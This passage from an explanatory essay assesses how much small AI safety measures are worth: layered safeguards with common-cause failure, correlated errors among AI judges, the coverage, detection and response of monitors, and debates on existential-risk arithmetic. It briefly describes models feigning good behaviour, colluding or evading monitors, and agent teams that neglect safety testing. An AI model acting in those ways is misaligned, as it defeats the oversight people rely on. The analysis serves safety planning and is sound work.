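Each assumption could be wrong. The shrunken estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the true effect could easily be 3.1 or 7.9 points. With the lower figure, 70% coverage, 40% compliance and half of the people switching to their phones, the reduction is 0.4 points. With the higher figure, 90% coverage, 80% compliance and a tenth of the people switching, it is about 5 points. The table also assumes that people who leave the warning on respond to it as much as everyone else. They may be the most careful employees, who would rarely have pasted a confidential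 file anyway.

The choice of similar measures matters just as much. If their effects had a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 3, the estimate of 10 points would shrink only to 7.8. Their average also has to come from a source that isn't inflated in the same way. An estimate of a new nudge's effect would be very different if it started from the journals' 8.7 points rather than the government units' 1.4. If the average of 3 points came from workplaces where many employees had switched the warnings off, it would already reflect partial compliance, and the adjustment in the fourth row would count that twice.

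After shrinking the estimate, the company should not also divide it by an exaggeration ratio. Shrinking already corrects for the chance that a large reported effect was due to luck, so correcting for it again would make the estimate too small.

### When the true effect is larger than it looks

Some flaws in a study make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a safeguard halves a model's misalignment rate from 20% to 10%, but the grader misses a fifth of the bad actions and wrongly flags a tenth of the good ones. The measured rates will be 24% and 17%, a reduction of 7 points instead of 10. If the grader makes the same errors with both versions, we can recover the true effect by dividing the measured reduction by 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. Unlike the bias of the judge who favoured wordy answers, these errors affect both versions alike.

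Partial compliance has a similar effect. If 60% of the people assigned to an AI tool use it, and 10% of the control group secretly use it too, use differs between the groups by only 50 percentage points. An average gain of 3 points then implies a gain of 6 points for those who used the tool because of the trial, as long as assignment affected results only by changing who used the tool. A company that expects the same partial use should plan on 3 points, while one that can get everyone to use the tool might expect closer to 6. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should also look at the 6-point figure, since a determined attacker will use the tool.

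A test can also be too easy to show an improvement. In one of Gringras's examples, a model scored 90% on a bias benchmark when it chose from a list of answers and 99% on the same questions without the list. A safeguard that removed every biased answer would raise the first score by 10 points but the second by only 1. Developers who see almost no gain on a test that models nearly always pass should try harder questions before they abandon the safeguard.

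Averages can hide large effects too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discusses a reanalysis that corrected hundreds of nudge studies for publication bias and found an average effect close to zero. But those studies used different nudges, outcomes and people, so the average doesn't give the effect of any particular nudge. DellaVigna and Linos likewise think 1.4 points probably understates what nudges can do. It is an average over every version the units tried, but an agency can adopt the best one. It also leaves out changes to the default option, which often have larger effects. The nudges cost almost nothing to send, so even 1.4 points may be a good return.

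Shrinking an estimate of a safety measure's effect towards the average for other measures is a mistake if the measure works differently from them. An undo button that lets staff restore any deleted file works differently from a warning. Both are meant to prevent lost files, but that alone is not a reason to shrink the estimate of the button's effect towards the average for warnings.

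## Work out what one more safeguard adds

Even a corrected estimate of a safeguard's effect can overstate what it would add at a company that already has other safeguards, because those would have stopped some of the same failures. For example, a company with backups could already recover some of the files that a monitor would protect.

This matters in AI safety because developers increasingly rely on defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

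### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a harmful action by an AI agent has to get past three safeguards, and each misses 10% of such actions. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A fourth independent safeguard with the same miss rate brings this down to 0.01%. Layering safeguards is attractive because no single one has to be very good. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

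Real safeguards are somewhere in between because of common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Rausand's risk assessment lecture *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors on the same pipe connection. If solids plug the connection, neither sensor can detect high pressure, however reliable each one is.

Engineers often estimate such failures with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. If each of n layers misses a share q of bad actions, the share that gets past all of them is about

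βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that a shared cause defeats every layer at once. The second is the chance that each layer fails for its own reasons. With q and β both at 10%, three layers miss 1% + 0.07% = 1.07%. A fourth layer shrinks only the second term, so the total falls to 1.01%.

| Layers, each missing 10% | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
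| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 3.00% |

In the column for β = 10%, the fourth layer catches 90% of bad actions in general but only about 6% of those that get past the first three. The company should use the 6% figure to decide whether to add the layer. Halving β to 5% would lower the share of bad actions that get past all three layers to 0.59%, an improvement about seven times as large as the one from adding the fourth layer. Even a β of 1% would raise the joint failure rate of Dung and Mai's ten techniques from one in ten billion to one in a thousand.

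The model assumes that all layers have the same failure rate, that a shared cause defeats every layer or none, and that all other failures are independent. The second assumption is often wrong, since a weakness may defeat two layers out of three. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, compared six models of 30-component systems, all with the same dependence between any two components. When each component shared half of its failures with any given other component, the first failure hit an average of 1.9 to 15 components, depending on the model. So knowing how often two safeguards fail together doesn't tell us how often all of them do.

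Rausand also points out that lowering β in the formula turns shared failures into independent ones instead of removing them. This makes little difference here. If the company removed half of the shared failures altogether, the total would be 0.57% rather than 0.59%.

For industrial equipment, engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses another checklist, which gives 30% in the worst case. To find shared causes, engineers look for what the equipment has in common, such as design, software, staff, procedures or location.

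### How often AI systems make the same mistake

There is no established β for AI safeguards, but AI systems that do the same job often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers. The judges were five small models, each with two kinds of prompt, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.206. The ten were therefore worth only 3.5 independent judges, using the formula for effective sample size, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206). An eleventh judge of the same kind would add about 0.1, and the total would stay below five however many more were added.

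Better models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. This implies that when one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of nearly 60%, twice the worst case on the engineers' checklist. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that the benchmark wrongly marked as errors, in which case the true figure is lower.

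Software shows a similar pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs, written by AI agents to the same specification, on the same million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Different models, writing in different programming languages, had made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points where they needed the smallest circle containing them.

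A majority vote among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, when the programs ran singly, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 per million. Voting can overrule one bad program but can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which majority votes among five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently.

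These experiments compare systems doing the same job. A company's safeguards may be more varied, for example a training method, a monitor and a human reviewer, so they may share fewer failures.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask which failures different alignment techniques share. Three of their seven techniques fit easily into current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a version in which an AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The other four are debate, representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and trains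 a stronger one on the result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

The table gives their verdicts on seven conditions that could make a technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
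| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
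| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

The three easiest techniques to use share five of the seven failure conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, but nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model, and the mathematical results behind its resistance to deception depend on idealised assumptions.

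Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning from the literature, without running tests, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They also contradict themselves about iterated amplification, which they mark in their table as not prone to deception or collusion but describe in the text as possibly prone to both. Counting these as weaknesses would raise its total from two to four and weaken their case that it is one of the two techniques with the fewest.

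A more basic limitation is that the verdicts are mostly yes or no. A condition counts if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could mean 2% or 90%. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing in the same cases. Early deception might defeat RLHF in most models and representation engineering in only a few. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that the techniques fail independently, but it can't be used to estimate β.

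Experiments could change the conclusion in either direction. Researchers could train models with several techniques, create each condition, and count how often the techniques fail on the same model. If they rarely failed together, the overlap in the table would matter much less. Including other kinds of safeguard could also change the result. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising because these methods work so differently.

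### Coverage, detection and response

A monitor prevents harm only if it observes the action and flags it as harmful, and someone or something then stops the action in time. The share of harmful actions stopped is coverage × detection × response, where each rate is measured only on the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose a monitor observes 60% of harmful actions and flags 90% of those, and staff act in time on 30% of the flagged cases. Then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 16%, of harmful actions are stopped.

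| Change | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2% |
| Detection rises from 90% to 99% | 17.8% |
| Coverage rises from 60% to 100% | 27.0% |
| Response rises from 30% to 60% | 32.4% |

Raising detection to 99% cuts the harmful actions the monitor misses by nine tenths but adds less than 2 percentage points to the result. Doubling the response doubles the result. Researchers usually publish the detection rate, which is easy to measure on a benchmark, while coverage and response depend on how a company uses the monitor. A detection rate measured on ordinary cases may not hold against an adversary trying to avoid detection.

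Better detection can make the result worse, because the factors affect one another. The company's agents wrongly delete one file in each of 200 runs out of 10,000. Its monitor observes 6,000 runs, including 120 of the bad ones, and flags 108 of those. If it also flags 5% of the 5,880 harmless runs, staff receive 402 alerts. With time to check only 120, they respond to about 30% of the alerts.

Now suppose the company makes the monitor more sensitive. Detection rises from 90% to 99%, but false alarms rise from 5% to 10%. Staff receive 707 alerts and can check only 17% of them, so the share of bad deletions they stop falls from 16% to 10%. If the company instead keeps detection at 90% and cuts false alarms from 5% to 2.5%, the share rises to 25%.

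Crime researchers have measured how much the response matters. Welsh and Farrington (2009), in *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention*, found that surveillance cameras lowered crime by 16% compared with control areas, largely because of cameras in car parks. The College of Policing (2015) and the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal summarise a later review of 76 studies. In that review, cameras that staff actively watched had larger estimated effects than passive cameras, and only the actively watched cameras had a statistically significant effect. This fits the product, but cities may have assigned staff to the places where cameras could help most. Cameras can also deter people without anyone responding, which the product leaves out.

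Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, but a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were probably correct, because the software often warns about risks the doctor has already considered. The figures show that an alert often doesn't change the prescription, but not how many dangerous prescriptions got through. Most employees similarly closed their phishing lessons within a minute.

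A human reviewer may also trust an AI too readily (automation bias). In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Many of these tasks were not safety reviews, but the result suggests that companies should measure how many of the AI's errors a reviewer corrects before they count a human check as a full extra layer.

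### When a safeguard displaces caution

The calculations so far have assumed that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. But people may become less careful when they know something else is protecting them, just as a warning label may give false reassurance.

Suppose staff who check an agent's actions by hand miss 10% of the harmful ones. A second, independent check that stops half of what they miss would lower this to 5%, and the staff would have to miss 20% to cancel the benefit. But the monitor that stops 16% would lower the rate only to 8.4%, and the staff would cancel that benefit by missing 12% instead of 10%. The weaker a safeguard is, the less careless staff have to become to cancel its benefit.

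When people take more risks because they are better protected, economists call it risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because protected drivers took more risks and the additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively.

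Later research on seat belts suggests the opposite. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws and found that belts saved the lives of people in cars, without a significant increase in deaths among others. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had predicted, though riskier driving may not be the reason.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people cancel out every safeguard. The results may differ because drivers feel the benefit of better brakes whenever they stop and can use it to drive faster, while a seat belt helps only in a crash. By the same reasoning, a monitor would reduce busy staff's caution more if it let them skip a tedious check than if it ran without changing their work.

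AI agents can also become less careful when they share a task. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They scored safety as the share of sepsis patients the program caught. The team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and about 35 points lower with two other models. The difference was small with two less capable models.

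Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a problem they often treated it as outside their task. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and give the team a written safety specification.

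The experiment used only Claude models. The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different trade-off between the two. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was only 3 to 17 points. The reviewers also did not clearly make the teams less careful. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a safeguard can fail because nobody feels responsible than that adding a safeguard weakens the others.

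### When a weak layer is worth adding

A safeguard that performs poorly overall can still be the best one to add if it fails differently from the others. For example, the three layers that together miss 1.07% of bad actions would miss 1.01% with a fourth layer of the same kind, which misses 10% on its own. Adding instead a layer that misses half of all bad actions, but fails independently of the others, would lower the rate to 0.54%, about eight times the reduction. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques that fail differently over more reliable ones that fail in the same way.

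Safeguards with different designs can still fail in the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of AI judge made correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, however, leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as models from the same developer.

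Mixing strong and weak judges worked better in that experiment. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small one averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote, which gives weak judges as much influence as strong ones, improved only from 90.0% to 91.5% correct, and three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%. With only 400 questions, these differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

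A developer can most directly measure what a new layer adds by collecting the bad actions that the existing layers miss and testing the new layer on those. If the existing layers miss 1.07% of bad actions, the developer needs about 9,300 bad actions to collect 100 misses. With fewer, the developer can still check whether the new layer and the existing ones tend to fail on the same cases.

A monitor can also be useful for the information it provides, even if staff respond too late to prevent harm. The monitor with 60% coverage and 90% detection records 54% of harmful actions, although staff stop only 16%. If the same fault causes five bad deletions, and the monitor has a separate 54% chance of recording each, the chance that it records at least one is 1 − 0.46⁵, or 98%. If an engineer uses the records to find and fix a fault that causes 50 of the 200 bad deletions, the fix prevents more losses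 than the 32 that staff stop directly. The records help only if someone reads them, and they will never reveal a fault that occurs only in the 40% of cases the monitor doesn't observe.

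## Weigh a small effect against large stakes

The fourth layer of monitoring lowered the share of bad actions that got past every safeguard from 1.07% to 1.01%. If a company's agents attempt a million bad actions a year, that layer stops 600 more of them, and one of those might have been a disaster. An effect that is small in each case can matter if there are many cases or if a single failure is bad enough.

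### Effects that add up

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in the result of a single batting attempt in baseball comes from differences in players' skill. In the American major leagues, batters get a hit in about 27% of attempts, and the standard deviation of their true averages is about 2.5 percentage points. Skill therefore explains roughly 0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) of the variance, or a third of 1%. Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to estimate this share, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%, about 75 times too high.

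Skill matters far more over a season, because luck partly averages out. If every player bats 500 times, the same figures imply that skill explains about 61% of the variation in their season averages. Over those 500 at-bats, a player who hits 32% of the time gets 50 more hits than one who hits 22% of the time.

This works only if the effects accumulate. Abelson suggests that the effects of advertising might accumulate, but in the experiment on covert persuasion, people who had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded.

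A safety measure's drawbacks also add up over many runs. The reminder that saves 5 files in 10,000 runs would save 5,000 in 10 million. If it delays each run by two seconds, 10 million runs lose about 5,600 hours. That is more than an hour per file saved, the same as for 10,000 runs.

### Drops of water

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984, in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", that it is a mistake to ignore an act's effects because they are imperceptible. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) describes his main example. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. Other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which distributes the water equally among the wounded. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice.

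Suppose the cart already holds 100 pints and 900 more people each add a pint. If none of those 900 pints relieved anyone's thirst, a man with a full pint would suffer as much as a man with a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that a benefit can be real even if nobody can feel it.

By this reasoning, even the essay about misaligned AI in a training set of 10 trillion tokens matters. The proportional estimate was that it raises the misalignment rate by 0.0000006 percentage points. If models trained on it made a billion hard choices a year, 6 more of those choices would be bad. Those 6 matter as much as any other bad choices, and the essay's benefits have to outweigh them.

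Shrader-Frechette agrees that we shouldn't ignore such effects but finds the example too simple, because real cases usually involve a small increase in the probability of harm. We also often don't know what other people's acts will add to ours. Parfit (1988) recognises in *What We Together Do* that another pint helps nobody if the cart is already full, because it only makes the cart overflow.

Later philosophers argued about acts that make a difference only at a threshold, such as buying a chicken. Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan argued that although a shop won't order fewer chickens because one customer stops buying them, some number of customers must make a difference. In Norcross's version, each time another 10,000 people give up chicken, the industry raises 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, an average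 of 25, which is the number one person eats in a year.

Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this calculation assumes we know nothing about where the threshold is. In Budolfson's example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Someone who knows this can be almost certain that buying one shirt won't cause him to print more, so the expected effect is close to zero instead of one shirt.

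Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts that such knowledge matters but doubts that we often have it. Spare stock moves the thresholds further apart but doesn't remove them, and a larger jump at each threshold can make up for the smaller chance of causing it. Effects that are invisible this year may also change what farmers invest in later.

Both sides therefore agree that the answer depends on what we know about the threshold. Good polls, for example, can show that a 1-point shift in opinion won't change the result of a vote.

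### A millionth of a percentage point

The case for caring about small effects is more striking when the outcome is human extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives.

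Bostrom's larger estimate, which includes minds that run on computers, is 10⁵² lives. Bostrom calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying those inputs actually gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger. The conclusion is the same with either figure, which shows how little it depends on getting the numbers right.

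Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes the calculation. The future holds 10¹⁶ lives only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%. We may be able to lower the risk this century, but we have much less influence over the risk in later ones.

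If we lower only this century's risk, the number of lives gained is roughly the reduction in risk times the lives in each century, divided by the risk in each later century. The table applies this formula to Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ and population of a billion.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million |
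| None for a billion years | 100 million |

Surviving this century is less valuable if the risk stays high in later ones, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway. Thorstad points out that people weaken their case for safety work when they argue that the world will always be dangerous. The case that safety work has astronomical value depends on the danger being high now and soon falling permanently.

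Thorstad applies the same correction to a published biosecurity estimate in which spending $250 billion lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One version put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century and the benefit lasts only one century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

Thorstad's last criticism is that the population may shrink. If the average woman has 1.66 children, one projection implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A 10⁻⁸ chance of saving 30 billion lives is worth 300 lives in expectation.

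These corrections are large, but they don't refute Bostrom unless we are very confident in them. Someone who gives the last row of the table a 1% chance still expects to gain at least a million lives. The disagreement is about how likely the optimistic future is. The case for preventing extinction also doesn't rest on that future alone, since the same reduction in risk saves an average of 80 of the 8 billion people alive today.

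### Very small chances of very large outcomes

Even if the optimistic future had only a one in a trillion chance of happening, it could still dominate the calculation if its population were large enough. Many people feel that something has gone wrong here, but the conclusion is hard to avoid without accepting another strange one.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, gives the example of a ticket that grants a dying person one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that grants ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²².

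There are three ways to respond, and each has a cost:

- Accepting every trade is reckless, because it gives up a sure benefit for almost no chance of an enormous one.
- Refusing at some point is timid, because it means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- Saying that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first means giving up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began.

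The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests instead that we stop using formal decision theory when the values are huge. People managed without it for most of history. But someone who stops using it still has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, and needs another way to compare the options.

A simple rule, such as treating any probability below one in a million as zero, leads to bad decisions in ordinary life. Suppose a seat belt has a 1 in 20 million chance of saving your life on any given trip. If you followed the rule, you would never bother to wear one, although wearing it on all of 40,000 trips would lower your risk of death by 0.2 percentage points.

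The same mistake is possible in AI safety. If 10,000 people each lower the risk of existential catastrophe by one microdoom, or one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If each of them ignored their own contribution because it was small, we would lose a benefit that hardly anyone would call negligible. These contributions reduce a substantial risk, so doubts about betting on an almost impossible future are not a good reason to dismiss them.

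### Two measures with the same stakes

We can't choose between safety measures just by knowing that the stakes are enormous. In an invented example, a safety group has $12 million and four specialists for the next two years. It can either campaign for a bill that requires AI companies to report incidents or help those companies protect their models against theft.

| | Reporting bill | Protection against theft |
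|---|---|---|
| Reduction in existential risk (microdooms) | 2 | 12 |
| Cost | $1 million | $12 million |
| Specialists needed | 2 | 4 |
| Microdooms per $1 million | 2 | 1 |
| Microdooms per specialist | 1 | 3 |
| Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion | 16,000 | 96,000 |
| Expected lives saved, out of 10¹⁶ | 20 billion | 120 billion |

The stakes in the last two rows differ by a factor of more than a million, but in both rows protection against theft saves six times as many lives as the other option. The stakes multiply the lives saved by both options equally, so they don't change the ratio.

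The group should choose protection against theft because it has too few specialists to do both. The bill achieves twice as much per dollar, but it would take two specialists, and the other two could not do the security work alone. If the group backed the bill because "the stakes are enormous", it would give up 80,000 expected lives by the smaller estimate, and larger stakes would increase that loss.

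The stakes matter more when we compare these measures with ones that address other problems. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. With 8 billion lives at stake, the bill costs about $63 per expected life saved and the security work $125, so both look much better than bed nets. But this depends on the microdoom figures, which are far less certain than the evidence on bed nets. If the microdoom figures are 100 times too high, both measures cost more per life than bed nets, unless we also count future generations.

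Political attention can be scarcer than money. If legislators will pass only one AI law in the next few years, choosing a weak one means giving up whatever the best alternative would have achieved. Bostrom similarly argues that altruism is too rare to waste on "a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

### When the sign is uncertain

Side effects can also easily outweigh a small expected benefit. Suppose a measure has a direct benefit of 1 unit and normally distributed side effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The net effect is then positive only 58% of the time, although its expected value is still 1.

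| Direct benefit | Chance that the net effect is positive | Expected net effect | Expected net effect if we could learn it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 84% | 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 98% | 10 | 10.04 |

In the last column, we assume we could find out the net effect in advance and act only if it was positive. For the smallest benefit, that information would be worth 1.5 units, more than the measure itself. For the largest benefit, it would be worth almost nothing, because we would nearly always go ahead anyway.

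Someone who can't learn more should still adopt the measure if it costs less than 1 unit. *The Cluelessness Objection* similarly argues that saving a life can still have positive expected value, even though any act has distant consequences that nobody can foresee. But it is only a guess that the side effects average zero. If they average −2, the measure with a benefit of 1 is harmful on average, while the one with a benefit of 10 is still well worth having.

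Adopting many small measures helps only if their side effects are independent. A hundred measures like the first would have a total benefit of 100, and their combined side effects would have a standard deviation of 50, so the total would be positive 98% of the time. If every pair of side effects had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be positive only 61% of the time. Safety measures may well share a side effect, such as making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development.

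A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how hard it is to tell whether safety work does more good than harm. One writer estimated the value of a career in AI safety and argued that unexpected harms were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. A commenter replied that safety research could give decision-makers false confidence, draw talented people into building more powerful AI, or lead researchers to publish dangerous ideas. The commenter added that fixing small problems could prevent the minor disasters that would have made society take larger ones seriously. Another commenter warned that people who have made a career of safety work have a motive to believe it helps.

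The writer then accepted that the harms could outweigh the benefits, but thought they would have to be very large because the stakes were so high. This repeats the mistake made in choosing between the two measures. If safety research brings dangerous AI closer, that harm also affects the risk of extinction, so the same stakes multiply it. But the list includes no estimates of how large the harms are, so it doesn't show that safety work is harmful overall.

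### The climber who is certain to fall

*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, makes the most systematic argument that safety measures could backfire. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would fall further.

Their argument about AI has four premises. There will be a serious failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. And we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer.

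The argument includes the direction of each effect but not its size. Suppose AI is dangerous for the next 20 years, a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, and the potential harm from a failure grows by 10% a year. The table shows the expected harm for different yearly chances of failure.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of any failure in 20 years | Expected harm if the first failure ends the danger | Expected harm if failures can recur |
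|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 88% | 1.82 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 64% | 1.57 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.6 |

In the third column, halving the chance of failure from 20% to 10% increases the expected harm by 18%, as Cappelen and colleagues fear. Lowering it to 2% reduces the expected harm by 42%. A modest safety measure can therefore increase the expected harm even when a much stronger one would reduce it.

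In the last column, an early failure doesn't prevent later ones, and every reduction helps in proportion to its size. The argument therefore works only if an early, smaller failure would stop AI development or bring it under control. It might, if it frightened governments into acting. But counting on this means accepting at least 10,000 deaths in the hope that governments will respond well.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimists' view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer the optimists that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is increasingly hard to achieve, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever reach zero, but it doesn't have to. In the table, a 2% chance of failure each year is low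 enough to help if the danger lasts only 20 years. If the danger never ended, any constant chance of failure would eventually lead to one, and their argument would be much stronger.

The people the paper calls holists look beyond the first failure. In one of its examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though that makes the first successful attack larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They accept that this possibility makes the overall effect complicated.

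The last group recommends mitigation, which limits the damage when a failure happens. The authors don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they doubt it would be reliable enough against the worst failures, and warn that it could also change when failures happen. They concede that measures that both prevent failures and limit the damage could be a great idea, like handles fixed to the cliff that both prevent falls and soften them. Tools that let a developer detect and shut down a misbehaving model might also do both.

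### Adopt, test, bundle or drop

A measure is worth adopting if its expected benefit exceeds that of the best alternative use of the same resources, and if plausible side effects would not outweigh that benefit. A measure with a small effect can pass this test if it takes few resources and is easy to undo. For example, a company can remove an undo button a month after adding it, while a legislature may need years to repeal a law.

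Testing makes sense when the result could change the decision and the test costs less than the information is worth. In the example with a benefit of 1, a perfect test would be worth up to 1.5 units, and a realistic one would be worth less. There is no reason to run the test, and the measure should be dropped, if even the most favourable plausible result would fall short of the break-even effect or if a better measure needs the same money or staff.

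Some measures are nearly worthless alone but valuable together. Suppose thieves have four ways to steal a model, each of which works 90% of the time, and they try all of them.

| Routes closed | Chance of theft | Reduction from the latest closure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 90% | 9 |
| 4 | 0% | 90 |

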